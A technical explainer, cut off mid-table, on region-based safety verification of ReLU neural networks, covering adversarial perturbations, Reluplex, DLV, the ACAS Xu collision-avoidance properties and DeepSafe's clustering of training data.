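# Region-based safety verification of neural network classifiers and collision-avoidance controllers

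## What it means for a region of inputs to be safe

Region-based safety verification is a way to prove that a trained neural network behaves correctly on every input in a chosen set, called a *region*, and not only on the inputs someone has tested. A region might contain all images that differ only slightly from a given photograph, or all encounters in which another aircraft is close by and straight ahead. A program called a *verifier* takes the network, the region and the required behaviour, and tries either to prove that the network meets the requirement everywhere in the region or to find an input where it fails. Since early on, researchers have tested verifiers on image classifiers and on the small networks of ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid a collision.

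### Classifiers and the gaps between tests

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or sensor readings, and computes a score for each possible label. Its answer is the label with the best score, which usually means the highest. A neural network computes the scores in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and then applies a simple nonlinear function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). In symbols, a hidden layer turns the vector v into

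ReLU(Wv + b),

where training has fixed the weights W and the constants b. The last layer usually omits the ReLU, so scores can be negative.

A ReLU is always in one of two states, active or inactive, and in either state it is a linear function. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear: it divides the space of inputs into flat-sided pieces and computes a linear function on each. The pieces can be very small. Take a network with a single input x between 0 and 1 and two labels. The intended label always scores 0.5, and its rival scores

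100·ReLU(x − 0.50) − 200·ReLU(x − 0.51) + 100·ReLU(x − 0.52).

The rival label's score is zero up to x = 0.50, rises to 1 at x = 0.51, then falls back to zero at x = 0.52 and stays there. So the network gives the wrong label only between 0.505 and 0.515. Testing it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 gives eleven correct answers.

A finer grid would soon hit the spike when there is only one input, but with hundreds of inputs even a coarse grid has too many points to check. MNIST, for example, is a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, labelled 0 to 9. Each image has 784 grey pixels, so a grid with only two brightness levels per pixel would contain 2⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with 237 digits.

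Random sampling around an input can miss nearby errors. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first described *adversarial perturbations*, which are small changes to a correctly classified input that make the network misclassify it. One of the MNIST networks tested had two hidden layers of 200 units, with a smooth function in place of the ReLU. It classified every training image correctly and misclassified 1.54% of the test images. Optimising the change to each training image reduced the network's accuracy on those images to zero. The changes had an average size of 0.065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 4.3% of images. Szegedy and colleagues pictured the adversarial inputs as low-probability "pockets" that sampling around an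 example rarely hits.

A directed search finds pockets of unsafe inputs far more often than sampling does, but failing to find one does not prove that the region is safe. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a set of test problems for verifiers, includes 206 problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The networks in those problems were trained so that a standard gradient-guided attack misses inputs that violate the required property.

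### Regions and distances

The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) states the general verification problem as showing that every input x in a region X gives an output f(x) in a set Y. For a classifier, Y is the set of score lists in which the intended label has the highest score.

The plainest region is a *box*, which gives every input variable its own lower and upper limit. A *ball* instead contains everything within a distance r of a centre c, and its shape depends on how one measures distance. Three measures are common:

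- L1, or Manhattan distance, adds up the differences: Σ |xᵢ − cᵢ|. In two dimensions the ball is a diamond.
- L2, or Euclidean distance, is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(Σ (xᵢ − cᵢ)²). The ball is a disc.
- L∞ is the largest single difference: max |xᵢ − cᵢ|. The ball is a square, so it is a box with equal sides.

A *polytope* is a set defined by a finite list of linear inequalities. Boxes, L1 balls and L∞ balls are polytopes. The L2 ball has a curved surface, so no finite list of linear inequalities describes it exactly. Many verifiers use linear constraints, and Liu and colleagues give this as the reason L1 and L∞ are the common choices.

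Which of two changes to an input is smaller can depend on the distance measure. Brightening all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 moves it a distance of 0.1 in L∞, 2.8 in L2 and 78.4 in L1, while turning one pixel from black to white moves it a distance of 1 in all three. For any two points, the L∞ distance is at most the L2 distance, which is at most the L1 distance. Hence, for the same centre and radius, the L1 ball sits inside the L2 ball, which sits inside the L∞ ball. A safety proof for the L∞ ball therefore covers all three, but a proof for the L1 ball does not extend to the other two.

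Another problem is that a ball makes little sense when it combines inputs with different units, such as feet and radians, unless they are first rescaled to comparable ranges. A box avoids this problem because each variable has its own limits.

### Safe, unsafe and undecided

Let R be a region and l the label that every input in it ought to receive. R is a *safe region* if

for every x in R and every other label l′: score(x, l) > score(x, l′).

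The difference score(x, l) − score(x, l′) is the *margin* of l over l′, so safety means that l has a positive margin over every other label throughout R. The user supplies the label l. A proof of safety shows that the network assigns l to every input in R, but not that l is the correct label for all of them.

Verifiers usually work on the negation:

there is an x in R and a label l′ other than l with score(x, l′) ≥ score(x, l).

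Negating the property turns a claim about infinitely many inputs into a search for one. An input that satisfies the negated statement is a *counterexample*. (As a precaution, a tie counts as a failure.) The names of the possible outcomes come from logic solvers. *Sat*, for satisfiable, means that a counterexample exists and the region is unsafe. *Unsat* means that none exists, so the property holds. Newcomers often confuse the two, because "unsat" is the desired result. *Timeout* means that the verifier reached no answer in the time allowed, and some tools can also return "unknown" when their method finishes without an answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the annual competition for these tools, which still uses this convention. Each specification describes a counterexample, and a tool proves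 the property by showing that no input fits the description.

Anyone can check a sat answer by running the network on the counterexample. An unsat answer usually has no such easy check, so its reliability depends on the verifier. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds.

The one-input network above shows how a method can be sound but incomplete. Suppose the region is the interval from 0.6 to 1, where the rival's score is exactly zero and the network is always right. A fast method computes the range of each ReLU separately, getting 0.1 to 0.5, 0.09 to 0.49, and 0.08 to 0.48. Combining the worst cases gives an upper bound of 50 − 18 + 48 = 80 on the rival's score. This bound is valid but too loose, because the worst cases cannot occur together. The method therefore cannot rule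 out a rival score above 0.5, and it returns "unknown" even though the region is safe.

Sampling can fail in the opposite way, by missing violations. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, estimates the range of the network's outputs by sampling and optimisation, and answers unsat if the estimated range excludes a violation. The true range may be wider, so the tool's own description in the report by Ladner and colleagues calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound".

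Published definitions differ on how to classify a false alarm, in which a verifier reports a violation that does not exist. Liu and colleagues treat it as a failure of completeness. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a sound verifier to produce only valid proofs and only genuine counterexamples, so a false alarm is a failure of soundness. Under both definitions, a verifier that declares an unsafe region safe is unsound, and this error matters most for safety.

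Even a complete verifier can time out, because no known method avoids very long running times in the worst case. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early exact verifier of the same name and proved that the verification problem is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues also proved their procedure sound and complete, but only for exact arithmetic. Their program used rounded arithmetic for speed, and they acknowledged that its soundness was therefore not guaranteed.

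### All wrong labels, or one

Safety in the full sense rules out every wrong label. Networks often can't meet this standard, and their users sometimes don't need it. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car whose network classifies traffic lights as red, yellow or green. If the network mistakes green for yellow, the car may slow down unnecessarily, which is tolerable, but confusing green with red is not.

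A region around a photograph of a green traffic light is fully safe if the network scores green above both yellow and red on every image in the region. If a verifier finds one image that the network labels yellow, a yes-or-no report would only record the region as unsafe. But green may still outscore red on every image in the region, and if a verifier proves that, the network never labels an image there red. Gopinath and colleagues use the term *targeted safe region* for a region where the network never gives one particular wrong label, although it may give others. A region that is safe against every wrong label is fully safe, so a verifier can check the labels one at a time.

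### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu belongs to ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems developed under the US Federal Aviation Administration, and is the version for drones. It considers the drone itself, which the literature calls the *ownship*, and one nearby aircraft, the *intruder*. Seven inputs describe the encounter:

| Input | Unit |
|---|---|
| Distance from ownship to intruder | feet |
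| Angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians |
| Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians |
| Speed of the ownship | feet per second |
| Speed of the intruder | feet per second |
| Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | seconds |
| Previous advisory | one of five |

The output is one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left or weak right at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left or strong right at 3 degrees per second.

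The advice originally came from a table. Engineers modelled encounters as a decision problem under uncertainty, solved it by computer in advance, and stored a score for each advisory in each situation. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a table with 120 million grid points and 600 million scores, which took up over 2 GB even after the engineers had reduced it by a factor of 180. That was too much for certified aircraft computers, and new hardware is slow and expensive to certify. Julian and colleagues thought anything below 120 MB would be small enough.

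They therefore trained a neural network to imitate the table. A single network needed only 2.4 MB, but computing an advisory took 50 times as long as looking it up. So they trained 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of previous advisory (five options) and time to loss of vertical separation (nine values between 0 and 100 seconds). Only one network has to run in any given situation, and all 45 together take up less than 3 MB. Because the choice of network accounts for two of the seven inputs, each network takes only the other five. Each has five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, 300 in all.

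The released networks select the output with the lowest score, because lower scores are better. The 2018 paper uses the opposite sign. The definition of a margin therefore applies to the released networks only after the sign of every score is reversed.

In 10 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ with the final version of the networks and 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ with the table. Julian and colleagues stated that no number of such simulations could guarantee correct behaviour in all possible states, and they suggested formal verification as a further step.

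One of the properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for these networks applies to a box-shaped region of inputs. In this box, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead, and flying almost directly towards the ownship, with both aircraft near the top of their speed range. The property requires that "clear of conflict" never have the lowest score in the box. This requirement is targeted, since it forbids one advisory and allows the other four. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, call this kind of property *open-loop* because it concerns a single run of the network and does not consider the aircraft's later movements.

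As their title indicates, the 45 networks are an early prototype. According to Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, the operational system uses certified lookup tables, while the networks are the most widely used reference version in research. They compared five of the networks with the tables, state by state. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of states where the table gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where it calls for a turn. Some of the disagreement may arise because the networks probably learned from a different version of the tables. The five tables in the 2026 comparison have about 450 million states in total, nearly four times as many as the table that Julian and colleagues describe.

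## 2016 to 2017: the first exact checks of trained networks

Until 2016, exact verifiers could handle only very small networks. Katz and colleagues report that dedicated tools had typically managed a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Two research groups then handled much larger networks. A group at Oxford replaced the continuous region with a finite set of points and searched those. Katz and colleagues, at Stanford, built a solver that works on the continuous region directly.

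### Searching a region in steps

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, started from a single image and a region around it in which a person would give every image the same label. The user also chooses a set of *manipulations*, small fixed steps such as brightening or darkening certain pixels. The search applies these in every possible sequence, continuing each one until the image leaves the region. It checks the network's label after each step, and any change of label is a counterexample.

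A finite search can prove a continuous region safe only if the label cannot change undetected between the points it checks. Huang and colleagues call a manipulation *minimal* if any change of label along it would also appear at one of its two ends. They proved that if every manipulation is minimal and the steps together cover the region, a search that finds no change of label proves the region safe. Without minimality, the result applies only to the points checked.

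The assumption is partly justified for digital images, because pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255 and steps of one brightness level skip no possible image. With hundreds of pixels, though, such a search is as infeasible as testing every point of a grid. Huang and colleagues accept that finding minimal manipulations is impractical and refine the steps gradually instead.

One of their examples shows that a search in coarse steps can miss a change of label. They trained a small network to tell whether a point in the plane lies above or below a curve, and it was more than 99% accurate. They then searched a square with sides of length 2 in steps of length 1. The network gave all nine points the same label, although its label changed elsewhere in the square. They found the change only when they repeated the search on the values in the network's first hidden layer.

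Their tool, DLV, works through the layers in this way. To keep the search manageable, it alters only some of the values in a layer, usually those furthest from the layer's average, and treats groups of them as independent. On one MNIST network, DLV reported images safe when it could alter up to 40 of the 21,632 values in the first hidden layer. For most images, it found an error by altering no more than 100. DLV also ran on VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, where altering 0.2% of the values in the second layer changed the label of a street sign to "bird house".

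DLV could therefore find errors in very large networks, but its safety verdicts applied only to the chosen region, values and steps, and they covered the points in between only if the steps were minimal. Katz and colleagues made this objection in 2017 and offered a method that leaves no gaps between points. Huang and colleagues replied that it was unclear whether that method could scale, because it had worked on networks with 300 ReLUs and their own MNIST network had 630,016.

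### How Reluplex works

Reluplex takes its name from ReLU and *simplex*, a standard algorithm for finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. Everything in a verification problem except the ReLUs is linear, including the weighted sums in each layer, the limits of a box and the comparison of two scores. One could solve a linear problem for each combination of active and inactive ReLUs, but an ACAS Xu network has 2³⁰⁰ combinations (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), which is too many to try.

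Katz and colleagues instead let the solver ignore the ReLUs at first and repair them as it goes. They represent each ReLU by two variables, b for the value going in and f for the value coming out. Linear equations connect the f variables of one layer to the b variables of the next. The solver keeps a separate list of the pairs that must satisfy f = max(0, b), and then proceeds as follows:

1. It sets every variable to zero. The equations hold, but some variables may lie outside their permitted bounds, and later some ReLU pairs may not match.
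2. It brings the variables back within their bounds. At any time, the equations express some variables (the *basic* ones) in terms of the others. The solver can change a non-basic variable directly, and the basic ones follow. This is an *update*. To change a basic variable, it first rearranges the equations so that the variable swaps roles with a non-basic one, which is a *pivot*.
3. Once all variables are within bounds, it picks a pair that breaks the ReLU rule and changes b or f so that they match. This may push other variables out of bounds, in which case it returns to step 2.
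4. If it has worked on the same pair five times, it *splits* the problem into two cases. In one the ReLU is active, so b is at least 0 and f = b. In the other it is inactive, so b is at most 0 and f = 0.
5. It answers sat as soon as all the bounds, equations and ReLU rules hold together. It answers unsat if every case ends in a contradiction.

The threshold of five came from experiment. Any fixed limit guarantees that the search ends, provided the simplex steps follow a known rule that prevents endless loops. In the worst case, the solver splits on every ReLU and has to try all the combinations.

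*Bound tightening* usually prevents this. Each equation limits its variables. For example, if z = u − v, with u between 2 and 3 and v between 0 and 1, then z must lie between 1 and 3. If the bounds show that a ReLU's input b can't be negative, that ReLU is active throughout the case and needs no split. If b can't be positive, the ReLU is inactive and needs no split either. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

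Tighter bounds also expose contradictions, such as a variable's lower bound exceeding its upper bound. The solver then traces which splits caused the contradiction. If it finds one after eight nested splits but the fifth caused it, it can undo the last three at once.

### A network that returns its own input

Katz and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has one input x, two hidden ReLUs and one output y:

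b₁ = x, b₂ = −x, y = f₁ + f₂.

For any x from 0 upwards, the first ReLU passes x on and the second gives 0, so y = x. (Katz and colleagues describe the output as always equal to the input, but with these equations a negative input comes back positive. The example uses only inputs from 0 to 1, so this makes no difference.)

The question is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. Clearly one does, and Reluplex finds it in five moves:

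| Move | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| 1. Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y should equal f₁ + f₂ |
| 2. Raise f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ should equal max(0, b₁) |
| 3. Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ should equal x |
| 4. Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ should equal −x |
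| 5. Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

The solver lets an equation fail temporarily by giving it an extra variable that measures the mismatch and must end at zero. Moves 2, 4 and 5 each use a pivot to bring one of these extra variables back to zero. Move 3 repairs the broken ReLU. The solver reaches the answer sat without splitting, with x = 0.5 as the witness.

The same network can also give an unsat answer. If x ranges from −1 to 1, can y reach 1.5? Each ReLU could be active or inactive and could output as much as 1, so the bounds alone allow y to be as high as 2. Splitting on the first ReLU shows that y cannot reach 1.5. If the first ReLU is active, x is at least 0, so the second is inactive and y is at most 1. If the first is inactive, it outputs 0, and y is again at most 1. In the first case, splitting on one ReLU also fixed the other, which is how splits on a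 tenth of the ReLUs can be enough to decide the answer for a whole network.

### Why some problems must be hard

To prove that verification is NP-complete, Katz and colleagues translated a well-known logic problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a ReLU network. A 3-SAT problem has a set of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each with three items. An item is a variable or its negation, and the task is to make at least one item true in every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

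1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r)

equals 1 if at least one of the items p, q and r is true, and 0 if none is. A negated variable enters as 1 − x. The network computes this value for each of m clauses and adds up the results, so its output is m exactly when the inputs solve the problem. A fast method for deciding whether the output can equal m would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. Nobody knows such a method, and none exists unless P = NP.

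The original proof had flaws, which Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired. A network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the construction needs a component that rules out values in the middle. Katz and colleagues used ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), with a very small ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. But every x from 0 to 1 meets that requirement. At x = 0.5, for example, the result is 0. Sälzer and Lange replaced the component with

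ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. They also filled a gap in the argument that the problem belongs to NP, so the theorem stands.

They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, but is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. The difficulty comes from the combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, because the problem is linear once their states are known.

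NP-completeness describes the worst case, so a particular network and region may be much easier to verify. Disproving safety can also be easier than proving it, because a solver can stop at the first counterexample but has to rule out every case to prove safety.

### Ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple, satisfiable queries about two ACAS Xu networks. Within four hours per query, two of the solvers answered none, two answered two each, and one answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds each.

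They then wrote ten properties that the networks should satisfy. Some apply to nearly all 45 networks and others to only one. In the table, "COC" stands for "clear of conflict", and the lowest score is best.

| | Encounters in the region | Requirement | Result | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder far away and much slower than the ownship | COC scores at most 1,500 | Holds on 41 networks; timeout on 4 | 394,517 |
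| 2 | Same as property 1 | COC is never the worst advisory | Holds on 1; fails on 35 | 463; 82,419 |
| 3 | Intruder close, straight ahead and approaching | COC is never the best advisory | Holds on 42 | 28,156 |
| 4 | Intruder close, straight ahead and flying away, but slower than the ownship | COC is never the best advisory | Holds on 42 | 12,475 |
| 5 | Intruder 250 to 400 feet away, approaching from the left | Strong right | Holds on 1 | 19,355 |
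| 6 | Intruder at least 12,000 feet away and well off to the side or behind | COC | Holds on 1 | 180,288 |
| 7 | Any position and heading, with large vertical separation | No strong turn | Timeout on 1 | – |
| 8 | Intruder behind and to the right, with large vertical separation; previous advisory weak left | COC or weak left | Fails on 1 | 40,102 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, ahead and to the right; previous advisory weak right | Strong left | Holds on 1 | 99,634 |
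| 10 | Intruder at least 36,000 feet away; previous advisory strong left | COC | Holds on 1 | 19,944 |

Reluplex ran 171 checks, of which 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 5 in a timeout. The 41 proofs of property 1 took four and a half days in total, or about 2 hours and 40 minutes per network. Together they needed 1.5 million splits, a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations in even one network.

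Property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks to which it applied, but this did not lead to a repair. All 36 networks handle situations in which the previous advisory was a turn, and their scores are strongly biased towards repeating it. "Clear of conflict" can therefore get the worst score even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable, so the property was stricter than the system needed. A counterexample shows that a network violates a written requirement, but someone still has to decide whether the network or the requirement is wrong.

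Checking property 8 revealed an error in the network itself. The property applies to the network used when the previous advisory was weak left and the aircraft have 100 seconds before they lose vertical separation. The intruder is behind and to the right, flying in nearly the same direction as the ownship, and the network should either continue to advise weak left or declare the aircraft clear of conflict. Reluplex found an encounter in which the network preferred one of the other three advisories, contrary to the lookup table it was meant to imitate. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to remove it.

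Reluplex timed out on property 7, so it did not determine whether the property holds. The property's region includes every position and heading out to 60,760 feet, and over such a large region the bounds fix few ReLUs in advance. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) reports a faster tool that finished the properties on which Reluplex had timed out. Reluplex also returned false counterexamples for two safe networks because of a rounding bug, according to *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018).

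### Robustness around single points

Writing properties like these takes knowledge of aircraft, and for many networks nobody has written an equivalent list. Researchers therefore also test the general requirement that small changes to an input should not change its label. A network is *δ-locally robust* at an input x₀ if it assigns the same label to every input within distance δ of x₀. The region is a ball centred on x₀, and the required label is the one the network assigns to x₀.

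Katz and colleagues tested this at five arbitrarily chosen inputs to one ACAS Xu network, using L∞ distance. The table gives the result and the time in seconds:

| Input | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.075 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | holds, 57 | holds, 609 | fails, 24 | fails, 239 | fails, 135 |
| 2 | holds, 5 | holds, 57 | holds, 285 | holds, 1,167 | holds, 5,880 |
| 3 | holds, 1 | holds, 53 | holds, 99 | holds, 436 | holds, 863 |
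| 4 | holds, 7 | holds, 656 | fails, 1,168 | fails, 977 | fails, 2 |
| 5 | holds, 6 | holds, 221 | holds, 1,331 | holds, 4,344 | holds, 14,560 |

At input 5, the proof took 6 seconds for the smallest ball and four hours for the largest. Small balls are faster to check because they confine the values inside the network to narrow ranges, so bound tightening can fix most of the ReLUs as active or inactive. Repeating the test at different radii can also narrow down the largest safe radius, which for input 4 lies between 0.025 and 0.05.

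A proof of local robustness does not show that the advisory at x₀ is right. A failure is also hard to interpret, because inputs 1 and 4 may lie near a point where the advisory should change, in which case a small safe radius is not a defect.

### Why labels cannot be robust everywhere

No useful classifier can be robust at every point, meaning that any two inputs within δ of each other get the same label. Suppose a network gives different labels to two points in a box. The straight line between them can be divided into steps shorter than δ, and the label must change across at least one step. The inputs at the two ends of that step break the rule. This is true however small δ is, so only a network that gives the same label everywhere can pass. In ACAS Xu, for example, "clear of conflict" has to change to a turn at some distance, and two encounters a foot apart on either side of that boundary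 rightly get different advisories.

A follow-up paper, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), avoids this problem by comparing scores instead of labels. A network is *(δ, ε)-globally robust* in a region if, for any two inputs in the region within δ of each other, each label's score differs by less than ε. A good network can meet this definition because scores can change gradually across a boundary. The definition still limits where labels can change. If every score changes by less than ε, the margin between any two scores changes by less than 2ε, so the label can change only where the winning margin is less than 2ε.

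Later definitions include the exception. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) requires a constant label only around inputs where the winning margin is large enough, and looks for the smallest margin that is sufficient. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) ignores label changes near a boundary if the network's confidence there is low. None of these definitions tests whether the boundary is in the right place.

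In 2017 the main obstacle to checking global robustness was the amount of computation required. Both inputs in a global check can vary, so the solver needs two copies of the network and twice as many ReLUs. The region is also much larger than the small ball used in a local check, so the bounds show fewer ReLUs to be always active or always inactive. Katz and colleagues could check local robustness for networks with several hundred units, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

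As a compromise for the time being, they recommended keeping one input fixed at x₀ and requiring every score to stay within ε of its value there for all inputs within distance δ. They tried this at five arbitrary inputs to an ACAS Xu network, with δ = 0.018. Three inputs passed at the strictest limit, ε = 0.01, a fourth passed at 0.02, and the fifth passed only at 0.03. That last proof took 38,161 seconds, more than ten hours. Because the method checks each of the five scores separately, they could also spread the work over five machines, which cut the time to 9,145 seconds.

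### Who chooses the regions

Every proof described so far covered a region that a person had picked. The five points in each robustness test were arbitrary, and δ and ε were set by hand. The ten properties came from knowledge of how the system should behave, but most of their regions are very small. The box for property 3 takes up about one forty-millionth of the volume of property 7's input range. In properties 5, 6, 9 and 10, the intruder's heading varies by less than one degree. The solver had proved nothing outside the chosen regions, and no one had a systematic way to decide which region to check next.

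Katz and colleagues listed the choice of points and distances as an open problem. They thought automatic methods would probably need to account for how the training inputs are distributed. Later in 2017, Gopinath and colleagues took this approach, clustering labelled training inputs to find candidate regions.

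## 2017 to 2018: finding candidate regions by clustering labelled data

Gopinath and colleagues first described DeepSafe in 2017 and published a peer-reviewed version in October 2018. DeepSafe groups labelled inputs that are close together and have the same label, draws a ball around each group, and uses Reluplex to check whether the network gives that label throughout the ball. The data therefore determine each region's centre, size and required label.

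### Splitting the data until each cluster has one label

DeepSafe groups the inputs with *k-means*, a standard algorithm that sorts points into k groups. It starts with k centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its points. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. K-means ignores labels, so a group can contain inputs with different labels. DeepSafe therefore reruns k-means on every mixed group until each group, or *cluster*, has a single label.

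For example, eight inputs might lie on a line, with label A at 1, 2, 3, 20, 22 and 24 and label B at 5 and 6. A first run with k = 2 separates the five inputs on the left from the three on the right. The left group contains both labels, so a second run splits it into {1, 2, 3} and {5, 6}. Label A ends up with two clusters because it occurs in two separate places.

| Cluster | Label | Centroid | Maximum distance | Average distance r | Region to check | Density |
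|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | A | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 to 2.67 | 4.5 |
| 5, 6 | B | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 to 6 | 4 |
| 20, 22, 24 | A | 22 | 2 | 1.33 | 20.67 to 23.33 | 2.25 |

The *centroid* is the average of the cluster's inputs and becomes the centre of the ball. Gopinath and colleagues set the radius to the average distance from the centroid to the cluster's inputs, rather than the distance to the furthest one. They do this because the edge of a cluster often lies where there are few labelled inputs, so the correct label there is less certain. The smaller radius also reduces the overlap between regions with different labels. If two such regions overlap, no network can pass both checks, because any input in the overlap would need two labels.

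The shorter radius can exclude some of the inputs that formed the cluster. In the example, the region around 2 no longer contains the inputs at 1 and 3. A cluster of two inputs doesn't shrink, since both are equally far from their centroid. A cluster of one has radius zero, so the only point to check is the input itself.

DeepSafe then ranks the clusters by *density*, the number of inputs divided by r, and checks the densest first. Gopinath and colleagues expect a cluster's label to be most reliable where many inputs with that label lie close together.

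This density is a rough measure because it divides by distance instead of volume. Ten inputs with an average distance of 0.1 have a density of 100, and so do a hundred inputs with an average distance of 1. But with five input variables, as in an ACAS Xu network, the second ball has 100,000 times the volume of the first and only ten times as many inputs. A region can therefore rank highly even if its labelled inputs are not closely packed.

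### Do all inputs in a cluster share its label?

A verifier needs to be told the right answer for every input in the region, while the data give it only for a finite number of them. Gopinath and colleagues fill the gap with a hypothesis. For a cluster with centroid c, radius r and label l,

if the distance from x to c is at most r, then the true label of x is l.

If this is true, any input in the region to which the network gives another label is misclassified. Reluplex can't check the hypothesis because it analyses only the network and has no access to the true labels.

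Suppose that, in the example above, B is the right label between 2.4 and 2.6, a strip that contains no labelled input. DeepSafe checks that the network gives the label A throughout the region from 1.33 to 2.67, which includes this strip. A perfect network would therefore fail the check, with a correct answer reported as the counterexample, while DeepSafe would call the region safe for a network that wrongly labels the strip A.

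Gopinath and colleagues list both possibilities as threats to the validity of their results. They argue false counterexamples should be uncommon, because clustering produces small neighbourhoods around known inputs, where the labels of those inputs are a good guide. They don't claim clustering could replace the network as a classifier in general, and they accept that irrelevant input variables can make the distances misleading. They also say regions can be wrongly called safe when the training data are not representative enough.

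Wrong proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples. A sat answer includes a specific input, which an expert can inspect and reject, but an unsat answer includes no input that could reveal that the cluster's label is wrong in part of the region.

The argument from small neighbourhoods also depends on the clusters being small. DeepSafe sets no upper limit on r, and ranking clusters by density only makes it less likely to check a wide one. The hypothesis has to be judged separately for each application, and the ACAS Xu and MNIST experiments give quite different impressions of how reasonable it is.

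### One query for each wrong label

For each cluster, DeepSafe sends Reluplex a separate query for every label l′ other than l. The query asks whether there is an input x with

Σ |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ r and score(x, l′) ≥ score(x, l).

An ACAS Xu cluster needs four queries and an MNIST cluster needs nine. For the ACAS Xu networks, the comparison of scores is reversed. If all the answers are unsat, the region is fully safe. If only some are unsat, it is a targeted safe region for the corresponding labels.

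The distance condition is easy to express in linear terms, even though it contains absolute values. One way is to add a variable tᵢ for each input and require

tᵢ ≥ xᵢ − cᵢ, tᵢ ≥ cᵢ − xᵢ, and Σ tᵢ ≤ r.

An input x lies in the L1 ball exactly when some choice of the t variables meets these conditions. With five inputs, there are eleven inequalities.

To save time, DeepSafe starts with the wrong labels most likely to produce a counterexample, because Reluplex usually finds one faster than it proves that none exists. It orders the wrong labels by their scores at the centroid, from the runner-up to the least likely.

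DeepSafe also gives Reluplex lower and upper bounds for each input variable within the cluster, so that bound tightening can fix more ReLUs in advance. The queries are independent, so separate machines can work on different clusters or different wrong labels.

### Clusters built with one distance and checked with another

Gopinath and colleagues built the ACAS Xu clusters with L2 distance. Reluplex can't represent the curved surface of an L2 ball, so they checked the L1 ball with the same centroid and radius r instead.

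Their 2017 justification contains a slip. They wrote that the L1 distance between two points is at most the L2 distance, when the opposite is true. For differences a and b in two input variables,

(|a| + |b|)² = a² + b² + 2|a||b| ≥ a² + b²,

and the same argument works for any number of variables. The point (0.3, 0.4), for example, is at L1 distance 0.7 and L2 distance 0.5 from the origin.

They are still right that the L1 ball lies inside the L2 ball, so every counterexample comes from inside the cluster. The inequality as they wrote it would put the L2 ball inside the L1 ball, and some counterexamples could then come from outside the cluster.

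The problem is how little of the cluster the L1 ball covers. In n dimensions, the two volumes are

L1: 2ⁿrⁿ / n!  and  L2: π^(n/2) rⁿ / Γ(n/2 + 1),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For r = 1 they compare as follows:

| Dimensions | L1 ball | L2 ball | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3.142 | 64% |
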